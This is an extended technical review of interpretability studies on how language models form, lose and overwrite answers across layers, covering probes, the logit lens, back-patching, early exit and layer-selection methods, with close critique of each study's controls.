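*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes how such a difference can arise, using Pythia checkpoints from different points in training. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural subject. The model's output layer can compare two verb forms only along one direction, the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. A probe learns its own direction from the labels, so it can succeed where the model's output fails if singular and plural subjects are well separated along some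 other direction.

During the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could detect the subject's number before the model's output or any intermediate readout expressed it. The output started to reflect the number once the state or the unembedding had changed enough for the two directions to line up. This delay is over training steps and the one in the code study is over layers, but the geometry is the same. A gap between a probe and the model's readout can close when existing information moves into a direction that the model can read. On this interpretation, the model has the answer at P and converts it during the brewing interval. But the probe may instead have assembled the answer from separate pieces of information, and the gap alone doesn't show which happened.

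With enough labelled examples, a trained reader can learn the task even from the states of an untrained network. In one of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments, a new decoder learned to write the next Collatz number from the states of a frozen encoder. With 1,000 training numbers, it reached 96% accuracy on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. With 50,000, it reached the same final accuracy on both. This decoder was a multi-layer transformer and could learn much more than a linear probe, but the result still shows that a reader's success depends on the number of labelled examples as well as on what the states contain.

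One way to make the comparison fairer is to train the self-decoding method too. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, did this with GPT-J, a 28-layer model, when they tested whether a single hidden state contains information about tokens further ahead. For example, the last state of "Madison Square Garden is located in" leads directly to "New", and they wanted to know whether it also contains "York". They compared three kinds of readout:

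- Linear models, trained on 100,000 tokens, predicted the later tokens from the state.
- Fixed prompts, such as a request to say more about something, received the state at their last position, much as in CSD.
- Learned prompts also received the state, but consisted of ten trained vectors instead of words. Pal and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each layer on 10,000 of the tokens and left the model itself unchanged.

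The learned prompts worked best. For the token after next, they matched the model's own prediction more than 48% of the time at the best layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the preceding token. Their accuracy was on average about 25% higher than the best alternative's, although they were trained on a tenth as much data as the linear models. The advantage over the linear models was largest for long words and for lowercase words that follow a space. Pal and colleagues suggest that the model's own layers can extract the information needed to complete such words more easily than a linear readout can.

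When a fixed prompt fails, the model's remaining layers may still be able to decode the state with a better prompt. Pal and colleagues make the same point about their own fixed prompts. In the code study, training a prompt for each layer would show how much of the gap comes from using the same untrained prompt at every layer. If trained CSD became correct at layer 5 for most programs, the brewing interval would mostly measure the weakness of the untrained prompt. If it still failed until layer 14, the evidence for a real change in the hidden state would be much stronger.

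This test has its own problem, because a trained prompt could also cause the remaining layers to finish a calculation they otherwise wouldn't. Training the prompt to reproduce the model's own output, as Pal and colleagues did, would limit this problem more than training it on the correct answers. A researcher could also weaken the probe by training it on fewer labels. In the SelfIE study, a probe with only 100 training examples did no better than self-decoding. Plotting the gap against the number of labels would show how much the gap depends on the probe's training.

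### The transfer test

The test in which Chen and colleagues moved states into a neutral prompt about the value of x is also relevant to whether J marks a change in what the model can do. The model wrote the right digit much more often with states from J than with earlier ones, and more often still with states from a few layers later.

The way J is chosen explains part of the jump, and the similarity between this prompt and CSD's prompt makes the problem worse. Both are short statements about a variable's value that leave out the program and stop where the digit should come. In the layers between P and J, the probe is often already right, so CSD is usually the reading that fails. A second prompt of nearly the same kind should also fail before J and do better at J. The transfer test therefore repeats much of the measurement used to choose J.

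The further rise after J is more convincing, because the definition of J doesn't require it. If most joint successes were lucky, success should have fallen in the next few layers, but it rose. States may also become easier to transfer with depth, whatever happens at J, which could explain the rise. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues would need to compare programs at the same layer, for example those that reached J at layer 14 with those that had not yet reached it.

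Most transfers from J still failed, so "readiness" guarantees little. CSD's task is easier than writing the next token, because CSD subtracts the bare line's preferences and compares only the permitted answers. For most programs, the state at J pushes the model towards the right answer when the prompt changes, but not strongly enough for the model to give it.

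## Why are some answers overwritten, and why do others never settle?

A model's provisional answer can be right at a middle layer but wrong in the output. To find out why, researchers delete or replace parts of the model and check whether the output changes. The wrong answer usually takes over in the last layers, though the components responsible differ between models, and the readout may partly explain why the change appears so late. Some answers may never settle because the model finishes an early step when too few layers remain to use the result.

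### False examples in the prompt

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of overwriting, covered 11 models and 14 datasets and used prompts with false examples. Each prompt showed up to 40 short texts with labels, such as "positive" or "negative", and then a new text to label. In the false prompts, the labels were consistently wrong, with every positive text labeled "negative" and every negative text labeled "positive".

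With 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after false labels than after true ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that fitted the false pattern, so it was following the pattern and not just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues read each layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies separated about halfway through the model, between layers 13 and 14, on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with true examples and fell with false ones.

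They then switched off parts of the later layers by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the average accuracy with false examples.

| Model | Full model | Late layers off | Only late attention off | Only late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, switching off late attention helped as much as switching off the entire late layers, while switching off the late MLPs made almost no difference. With true examples, GPT-J did only slightly worse without its late layers (64.0%) than with them (65.5%). The pattern is weaker in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, every difference is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points, so the evidence that late attention does harm comes mostly from GPT-J.

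Each layer has several attention heads, which attend to earlier positions in different ways. Halawi and colleagues used a toy task with plants, sports and animals to search GPT-J for heads that attend to the labels of similar examples. For example, when the new word was "beet", a head got a high score if it attended to the false label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". The heads found this way raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while for random sets of heads the difference was close to zero.

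Switching off the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples. Switching off five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on the toy task and tested them on the other 14 datasets, so they did not just pick heads that happened to suit the test. The rest of the gap may have remained because they missed some of the components involved, or because zeroing a head does some damage of its own.

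Whether the late layers spoil the answer here is debatable, because a reader could take a prompt that labels 20 positive texts "negative" as a request to use the labels that way. Halawi and colleagues also replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset. The early layers then did no better than chance under false examples, so their success with the original labels must have depended on the ordinary meaning of those labels. The late layers seem to replace that meaning with the one the examples imply.

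### Letters that models miscount

The correct answer to a letter-counting question doesn't depend on any examples in the prompt. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

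Linear probes did much better, finding the right count at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words they were not trained on. They could find it even when the model's output was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between the two tokens.

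To find where the right count loses, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens before and after the attention and MLP of each layer. They measured

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right count)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5 points and attention in the last layer by only 0.2. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

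The gap is weak evidence of suppression because it was measured on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In early layers, the lens gives every count a probability near zero, so the gap starts near zero. If the output is wrong, the gap must end above zero, so some late component has to widen it. Qwen's last layer may favour 1 on every prompt, even when 1 is right. Measuring the same components on correctly answered prompts would test this.

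Datta and colleagues report that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of the model's habitual, wrong answer by about 30 points, but widens the gap between that answer and the right count by only 17. If both figures describe the same prompts, the layer also raised the probability of the right count by about 13 points rather than suppressing it.

Replacing a model's activations gives more direct evidence. Datta and colleagues ran prompts with a changed word or letter and inserted activations from the original prompt, one component at a time. In Qwen2.5-3B, inserting the activations of one late attention head made the original answer less likely, which is consistent with that head suppressing the answer. They found no head that specialised in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. Many heads had mild effects, so the count may reach the last position only in weak, fragmented form.

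It is also unclear whether the models had counted anything, because the probe may do the counting if the state contains the word's spelling. Probing for the count of a letter that the prompt does not ask about would distinguish these cases. If the probe found that count just as easily, the state would hold the spelling and not an answer to the question.

The same patterns appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions. Most of these still scored only around 40%. The study did not test larger models or let the models reason in writing before answering.

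### Where the wrong digit takes the lead

In the code study, the right and wrong answers are both single digits, so their scores are easy to compare layer by layer. Chen and colleagues call a program overprocessed if the probe and CSD both give the right digit at some layer but the final output is wrong. They examined 112 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B overprocessed. The model's output was not a digit for 28 of them, which left 84.

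For each program, the logit lens was used to compare the right digit with the wrong digit that the model went on to output. The decisive crossover is the layer from which the wrong digit stays ahead until the end, and 82 programs had one. In 65 of these, it came in layers 22 to 27, the last six layers of the network, with 25 at layer 22 alone.

Decisive crossovers would cluster somewhat in the late layers even by chance, because each is by definition the last change of lead. If the lead changed at random, with a 23% chance at each layer, 79% of the last changes would fall in the last six layers, the same share as in the study. But layer 27 would have the most, at 23%, and layer 22 would have only about 6%. In the study, layer 22 had 30%, so something must change around that layer, either in the model or in what the lens can decode.

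Chen and colleagues worked out how much attention and the MLP each contributed to the wrong digit's gain at each crossover, and attributed the crossover to whichever contributed more. They attributed 53 crossovers to attention, including all 32 at layers 22 and 23, and 29 to the MLP.

To test these attributions, they removed only the part of a component's output that favours the wrong digit over the right one. That part lies along the direction

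d = γ ⊙ ( U[wrong] − U[right] )

Here U[wrong] and U[right] are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two digits, γ contains the scale factors of the final normalisation, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The table shows how often the output became correct.

| Programs | Number | Attention, at the crossover layer | Attention, from the crossover to layer 27 | MLP, at the crossover layer | Attention, random direction |
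|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a crossover | 82 | 13.4% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Attributed to attention | 53 | 17.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Crossover at layer 22 or 23 | 32 | 3.1% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 82 programs, removing the MLP's contribution did as well as removing attention's, but each removal worked better on the programs attributed to that component. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the 29 programs attributed to the MLP. At the crossover layer, MLP removal corrected 8 of these (28%) and attention removal corrected 2 (7%). In the attention group, attention removal corrected 9 programs and MLP removal corrected 5. The attributions therefore have some value, though these numbers are small.

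Removing a random direction is a weak control. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to d, and removing it barely affects how strongly the model favors one of the two digits over the other. Removing the direction between two other digits would be a stronger control.

At layers 22 and 23, where crossovers were most common, removal corrected only one of the 32 programs attributed to attention. It corrected eight of the 21 attributed to attention at other layers. Fewer layers remain after a later crossover, so the wrong digit has less chance to regain its lead. Chen and colleagues conclude that several late layers write the wrong answer together, with no single layer responsible.

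They repeated the attribution in all 16 models and found late crossovers throughout, but the component responsible varied:

| Model family | Share of crossovers attributed to attention | Models with a reliable result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 51% | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3 | 68% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama-2 and CodeLlama | 12.5% | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25% | 1 of 1 |

The study counted a model as reliable if the logit lens at its last layer matched its real output at least 90% of the time. The two should always match at that layer, so a mismatch points to a technical problem in the analysis. The first version of the study suggests several possible causes, including how the hidden states were stored.

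The analysis also assumes that there was a right answer to overwrite. In the first version, these programs reached their first joint-correct layer at about layer 8 on average, early enough that many of the successes could have been lucky. A crossover does not rule out luck, because it only requires the right digit to be ahead of one rival beforehand, not all nine. Reinserting the state from the joint-correct layer at a later layer corrects some overprocessed programs, which is better evidence that the right answer was there.

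### When overwriting helps

The letter-counting and code analyses looked for late changes in outputs that were wrong, so they could only find changes that did harm. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a task in which the model has to abandon its most natural answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is" with one word, under an instruction not to use "Paris". (The figures here come from a corrected revision, for which Rana reran every experiment.)

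In 903 of the 2,500 prompts, the forbidden word had a probability of at least 80% without the instruction. When the instruction was included, the model's top answer avoided the word in 465 of these prompts and used it in the other 438.

Under the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21. From layer 22, its probability rose whether or not the model went on to obey. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, ending at 22% on average, compared with 93% without the instruction. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising and ended at 86%, compared with 94% without the instruction. A reading at layer 25 would therefore show the probability of "Paris" rising in both cases, and the late reversal makes the model obey.

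Rana also measured how much each part of layer 27 added to the forbidden word's score. The MLP raised the score by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it failed, while attention lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8. Late attention in GPT-J also worked against the default answer by bringing in information from the prompt. That made GPT-J's answers worse because the examples in the prompt were false, whereas here it helps the model follow an instruction.

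Rana then took the last position's state from a run without the instruction and inserted it into a run with the instruction. In 125 prompts where the model had obeyed, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26. The rise of 0.38 at layer 27 shows little, because replacing the final state replaces the whole output. At layers 18 to 25, the rise was at most 0.07, so the remaining layers could still suppress the word, presumably by reading the instruction again.

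In another 125 prompts where the model had produced the forbidden word, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. For some of these prompts, naming the word in the instruction had apparently made it more likely. Across the full set, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

These results come from one model and one-word answers, but they show a gap in the code study. To learn whether late layers do more harm than good, Chen and colleagues would also have to count the programs in which a wrong digit ranked above the right one at layer 21 but the model still answered correctly. If these corrections were as common as the reverse, the late layers would be where the model decides between digits with similar scores.

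Rana's curves also suggest a simple explanation for the peak at layer 22. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B come from the same family and both have 28 layers. If the logit lens also reads almost nothing before layer 22 in the coding model, a wrong digit that had gained the advantage earlier would first appear at layer 22. That would fit with removal failing at layers 22 and 23, since the model would already have gone wrong by then. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens would help test this.

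### The same calculation written in two ways

Some programs never reach a layer where the probe and CSD agree on the right digit. This happens more often with unrolled loops than with ordinary ones, although the probe first finds the answer at similar depths in both. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared the two. To unroll the loop program from the first section, a programmer deletes the `for` line and writes out the update below it four times, one line for each pass.

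Both versions return 5 after the same four updates. Chen and colleagues built 107 matched pairs like this one, in which each update changes two variables that depend on each other, and tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on them.

In the matched pairs, the right digit's score was nearly the same in both versions up to layer 21. From layer 22, it was higher in the loop version, and the difference reached 2.76 at layer 26. If the other scores are equal, a difference of that size makes the digit about 16 times as probable relative to the alternatives. The lens's inability to read earlier layers may affect this result too, since the difference first appears at layer 22.

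Over layers 22 to 27, the MLPs added 1.34 to the loop's advantage and attention subtracted 0.97. The net gain of 0.37 is far less than the peak of 2.76. Either the last layer cancels much of the loop's advantage, or the figures are on different scales because the lens normalises each layer's state separately.

Chen and colleagues then took 70 pairs in which the model got the unrolled version wrong. They copied component outputs from the loop's run into the unrolled program's run and measured how much this closed the gap between the runs in the correct digit's score.

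| What they copied | Share of the gap closed | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| The loop's MLP output at layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| The loop's attention output at layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| An unrelated program's MLP output at layer 26 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

The first row shows a large effect on the score but a small effect on the output, which is possible because the gap concerns only the right digit. For example, if the right digit scores 10 in the unrolled program and 11 in the loop, while a wrong digit scores 12 in the unrolled program, closing the whole gap raises the right digit to 11 and the model still outputs the wrong one. The loops were also unreliable examples to copy. In the first version of the study, only 33.5% of loops of this kind reached a joint-correct layer and kept the answer, compared with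 14.6% of the unrolled programs.

The unrelated program's MLP output also closed 29.5% of the gap, about half as much as the matched loop's output at the same layer, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the matching calculation. A further control could transplant MLP outputs from an unrelated program with the same answer. If they worked as well as the loop's, the transplant would only be writing the digit into the state and would reveal little about how the model handles loops.

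Chen and colleagues conclude that late MLPs write the correct digit more strongly in the loop version, and they limit this claim to one model and one kind of program. But an MLP works on the state it receives, so a weaker late output in the unrolled version may result from an earlier problem. That problem can't simply be a lack of layers, because both versions need the same updates and pass through the same 28 layers.

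### A first step that comes too late

Depth may matter more for questions that combine two stored facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two facts, but the prompt does not name him.

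They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out "Imagine" or "the performer of". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could give both facts separately.

To see when the bridge appeared, Biran and colleagues copied states from the last token of "Imagine" into a prompt that makes the model describe what a state stands for. The model could name the bridge for 46% to 75% of the questions it had answered correctly, usually from early layers. The final answer typically became readable several layers later, at the last position of the original prompt. This suggests that the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine", passes that information to the end of the prompt, and then looks up his spouse.

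A model can fail at this even if it has learned both facts, because each layer has its own weights. The layers that can recall Lennon's spouse may already have run by the time the model identifies Lennon.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same prompt, and let the model continue, so that the information in the state passed through some of the layers a second time. They tried every pair of layers and counted a question as corrected if at least one pair produced the right answer.

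| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected, back-patch at "Imagine" | Wrong answers corrected, back-patch at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
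| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The timing only partly supports the "too late" explanation. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared three layers later in wrong answers than in correct ones. In Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in two models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers.

The back-patching results look stronger, but they depend on choosing the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how much repeated attempts can help. Testing how often at least one pair produces a particular wrong answer, such as another musician's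 spouse, would provide a baseline. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work.

In Llama 2 13B, the successful patches at the last position mostly moved states from upper layers to lower ones. This fits the idea that the model needed more layers, or layers with different knowledge, to finish the second step.

An experiment with small models supports the idea that later layers may lack what the second step needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on invented facts. The model saw each fact on its own, but only some in two-step questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though its lower layers had identified the bridge.

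Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learned in training. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to take a bridge found by the lower layers and look up a fact about it. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the model ran the same four layers twice, it could answer all types of two-step question. Back-patching has a similar effect on a trained model because it runs lower layers a second time.

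*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that a related fix substantially improved accuracy on two-step questions. The fix lets lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions.

On longer questions, the answers to each step don't become readable in strict order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used self-decoding on two- to four-step questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-step questions, Llama 3 8B's bridge first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

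Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can retrieve likely answers from the words of the question before it has computed the intermediate steps, and that later attention layers then select among them. These figures again record the first success at any layer, so an early reading that is right by chance counts as a success. Liu and colleagues found the inversion on four-step questions in Llama 3 even after filtering out noisy readings, but an early readable answer may still be a good guess rather than the result of all four steps.

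Models can struggle with two reasoning steps even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three birth years and three statements that a pair of people were born in the same year, and the model must combine them to answer a question. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from random guessing. The largest began to show the ability, but they lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

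Back-patching could also test whether the programs that never settle need more layers. Chen and colleagues corrected some of them by inserting an early state near the end of the network, but this leaves fewer layers to process it. Moving a late state of the unrolled program back to an earlier layer would give the model a second pass through the layers in between. To avoid choosing the best pair of layers after seeing the results, a researcher could select one pair on half of the programs and test it on the other half.

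## Would reading or reusing an earlier layer give better answers?

If a model has the right answer at a middle layer and loses it before the end, reading the middle layer should give a better result. But doing this for every question would give wrong answers to those the model only gets right near the end. The benefit depends on knowing which layer to use for each question.

### Stopping once the model is confident

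Early exit is a way to save computation, and it assumes that the later layers would only confirm an answer the model already has. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied it to T5, an older model with 8 layers in the half that writes text. After each layer i, the model works out a provisional next token and a confidence c(i) between 0 and 1. It outputs the token at the first layer where

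c(i) ≥ λ

and runs all 8 layers if the confidence never reaches the threshold λ. Schuster and colleagues tried three measures of confidence: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the similarity between the states after successive layers, and a small classifier that predicts whether the current token matches the final one.

Schuster and colleagues trained every layer to predict the next token, with more weight on later layers. Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction, so the middle layers of most models are harder to decode. When a model exits early on one token, it also never computes that token's states in the skipped layers, which later tokens may need to attend to. Schuster and colleagues filled in the missing states by copying the last computed state up through those layers.

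The copying did almost no harm. In one test, the model stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched its final output. It used an average of only 1.5 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. This rule requires knowing the final output in advance, so the test shows only how much computation a perfect confidence measure could save.

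To set a realistic threshold, Schuster and colleagues used sample prompts to find the lowest λ that kept the text within a chosen tolerance of the full model's, with 95% confidence. With a fairly loose tolerance and the probability gap as the measure, the model used an average of 2.6 layers per token for summaries, 1.8 for translation and 1.0 for questions about a passage. It ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast as the full model.

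Schuster and colleagues aim for agreement with the full model, so if an answer is right at layer 3 and wrong at layer 8, stopping at layer 3 counts as a mistake. They also offer a version that compares the output with reference answers, but it counts only the harm from stopping early and ignores any improvement. Their method builds on evidence of saturation, in which the top token stays the same from some layer onwards, but an answer that is later overwritten can be mistaken for a saturated one.

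### Why one exit layer does not suit every program

For the four invented models from the first section, stopping early would fix one answer and spoil another. At full depth, A and D answer the loop program correctly. If all four stopped at layer 18 and used the self-decoded digit, A and B would be right, so the score would still be two out of four. B would output the 5 that it loses in later layers, but D would output 6 because it has not finished computing the answer.

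Real programs divide in a similar way. Chen and colleagues call a program unresolved if the probe and CSD never agree on the right digit and no digit stands out in the late CSD readings. In the first version of their study, 26.4% of the programs given to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were overprocessed and 23.7% were unresolved, excluding those where the probe never found the answer. Stopping early might produce correct answers for some of the overprocessed programs, but the unresolved ones may need more computation.

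A confidence threshold lets the model stop at a different layer for each program, but this only helps if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. A rule that stops once readings are stable would stop model C almost immediately, with the wrong answer, 4. Chen and colleagues note that newer designs, which vary the number of layers per token or run layers repeatedly, still need a way to tell when extra depth helps and when it hurts.

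### Putting an earlier state back

Chen and colleagues tested whether an overprocessed program could be saved by its own earlier state. They took the state from the first joint-correct layer, J, and mixed it into the state two layers later in the same run:

h' = 0.7 · h(J+2) + 0.3 · h(J)

The remaining layers then ran as usual. On average over the six families, this corrected 47.8% of the overprocessed programs Chen and colleagues tried. Replacing the later state, which skips the layers in between, corrected 10.4%, about as many as guessing a digit would. They attribute this failure to the earlier state being shorter than the later ones. Rescaling it to the right length raised the figure to 31.5%.

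The blend is a milder change than it may seem. Since each layer adds to a running sum, h(J+2) equals h(J) plus whatever the two layers added. If Δ stands for that addition, the formula becomes

h' = h(J) + 0.7 · Δ

The blend weakens the contribution of two layers by 30%. This could partly undo an overwriting, but it could also undo useful work, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to resolved programs, which reach J and end with the right output.

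The table combines their results with the share of each kind of program in each family. Gains and losses are in percentage points of accuracy and again exclude programs in which the probe never found the answer.

| Family | Overprocessed programs corrected | Resolved programs still right | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value passing | 67.3% | 96.0% | 9.3 | 2.8 | +6.5 |
| Arithmetic | 39.6% | 60.0% | 14.1 | 10.5 | +3.6 |
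| Branches | 52.2% | 92.0% | 11.8 | 4.7 | +7.1 |
| Nested calls | 36.7% | 70.8% | 10.6 | 8.1 | +2.5 |
| Loops | 45.8% | 68.0% | 14.3 | 11.4 | +2.9 |
| Unrolled loops | 44.9% | 76.0% | 12.0 | 6.7 | +5.3 |

In arithmetic, 35.6% of programs are overprocessed, and the blend corrects 39.6% of them, a gain of 14.1 points. But 26.2% are resolved, and the blend gets 40% of those wrong, a loss of 10.5 points. The net gain is under four points, excluding the 38% of programs that never reach J, for which this blend is undefined.

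Even this estimate is fragile, because Chen and colleagues tested only about 50 overprocessed and 25 resolved programs per family. If the blend had broken 14 of the 25 resolved arithmetic programs instead of 10, the gain would have become a loss. Mixing in the state four layers after J instead of two corrected fewer programs and broke more. The same calculation then gives a net loss in all six families, from about 1 point for unrolled loops to 14 points for loops.

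It's also unclear whether the corrections depend on the right answer being in the state at J. In arithmetic, the blend turned about 40% of the wrong answers into right ones and about 40% of the right answers into wrong ones. A disturbance unrelated to the answer could do the same if the right digit were often the model's close second choice. Chen and colleagues argue that the resolved programs rule out a general correction effect, but the results on those programs mainly show how much damage the blend does. They didn't test blending in a random state or a state from an unrelated program, which would be a better control.

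The scoring method may inflate the success rate. According to the first version, this test took the highest-scoring digit as the answer, even if another token scored higher. In the component analysis, the model's final prediction was not a digit for a quarter of the overprocessed programs. If the correct digit already ranked first among the ten digits in some of those runs, the test would count them as corrected even if the blend did nothing. Applying the same scoring to runs without the blend would show how often this happens.

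For unresolved programs, Chen and colleagues took the state from P, the first layer where the probe is right, and mixed it into layer 24, 25 or 26, again at 30%. At layer 24, this corrected 22% of the unresolved programs in arithmetic, nested calls and unrolled loops, 30% in loops, 34% in value passing and 38% in branches. Far fewer resolved programs became wrong than in the first experiment. In four of the families, all 25 resolved programs stayed right, compared with 96% in unrolled loops and 84% in loops.

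These corrections may not depend on the early state either. P usually falls in the first few layers, where states are short compared with those at layer 24, so mixing one in mostly shrinks the late state to about 70% of its length. The later layers normalise their input, so they still add about as much as before, and their additions are around 40% larger relative to the state. That alone could change the answer for a program in which no digit has a clear lead. Shrinking the late state without adding anything would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not include that control. They caution that a late copy of the early state was not enough for most unresolved programs.

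Neither experiment is a method for improving a model's answers, because P and J are defined by the true answer. Someone who didn't know the true answer would not know which state to copy or which programs to treat. Rana's centroid moves and back-patching have the same limitation.

### Choosing a layer without the answer key

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, presents a method that chooses among layers using only the model's own scores. It works on multiple-choice questions. The model reads the question followed by each option in turn, and the logit lens gives each option a score at every layer, the average log-probability of its tokens. TRACE then looks for the most decisive layer, the one with the highest value of

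D(l) = margin(l) / (entropy(l) + 0.1)

The margin is the gap between the two highest option scores, and the entropy measures how evenly the layer spreads its probability over all options. A high D means one option is far ahead and the others have little support.

TRACE switches to the decisive layer's answer only if three conditions hold:

- The decisive layer and the final layer favour different options.
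- Some layer in the second half of the network, before the last, has a margin at least 2.7 times the final one.
- The final entropy is more than 70% of its maximum.

Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer.

This rule applies when the options' relative scores change in several ways across the layers. When there are only two options, or the scores move back and forth along one line, TRACE uses one of two other corrections, which it chooses using a ratio computed from the model's weights. For nine of the 15 models in the study, it combines the final scores with a summary of several layers. For the other six, it switches to the reading at layer 0 if the best option's tokens have an average probability below about 37%.

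Ranade tested the method on TruthfulQA and on two sets from HaluEval, in which models choose between a true and a false answer or summary. With the same settings throughout, accuracy rose for all 15 models on all three tests. The average gain was 12.3 points overall, with 6.7 on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on the HaluEval answers and 17.0 on the summaries.

The HaluEval gains are weak evidence of lost knowledge. At layer 0, no layer has run, so the state at each position depends only on the token there. A score from this state can reflect how well each word of an option follows the one before, but not what the question asks. Since every HaluEval question has two options, the six models that use layer 0 get all their HaluEval gains, which range from 2 to 30 points, from layer 0 scores. These gains must therefore come from the wording of the options.

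Many of the models also started below chance, including 13 of the 15 on the summaries, where guessing would score 50%. These models must have given the false summaries higher scores because of some feature such as smoother wording. With a bias like that, almost any change to the scores can raise accuracy. Qwen3-14B rose from 24.2% to 32.0%, but always choosing the summary it originally rejected would have scored 75.8%.

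TruthfulQA provides better evidence because nearly all the gain there comes from the decisive-layer rule. On one question, about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, all 15 models ended on an astrological stereotype. The true answer, that zodiac signs don't correlate with personality, had gained support at an earlier layer. TRACE recovered it in 12 models, kept the wrong answer in two, and switched to another wrong answer in one. In the 12 successful cases, it chose layers ranging from 3 to 31, so no fixed layer would have worked for all of them.

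Across all of TruthfulQA, the rule changed the answer to about 37% of questions but raised accuracy by only about 6 points. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or offset a correction by making a right answer wrong. The wording of the options could also affect the results, particularly when the chosen layer is as early as layer 3. Running the same rule on the options without their questions would show how much of the gain remains.

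TRACE's accuracy also depends on how it is set up. Using the decisive-layer rule for every question lowered accuracy in 25 of the 45 combinations of model and test. Ranade varied the settings on the same 45 combinations used for the main results, so a new test would be more convincing. On average, TRACE took 2.3 times as long as ordinary scoring, and it works only on questions that come with a list of options.

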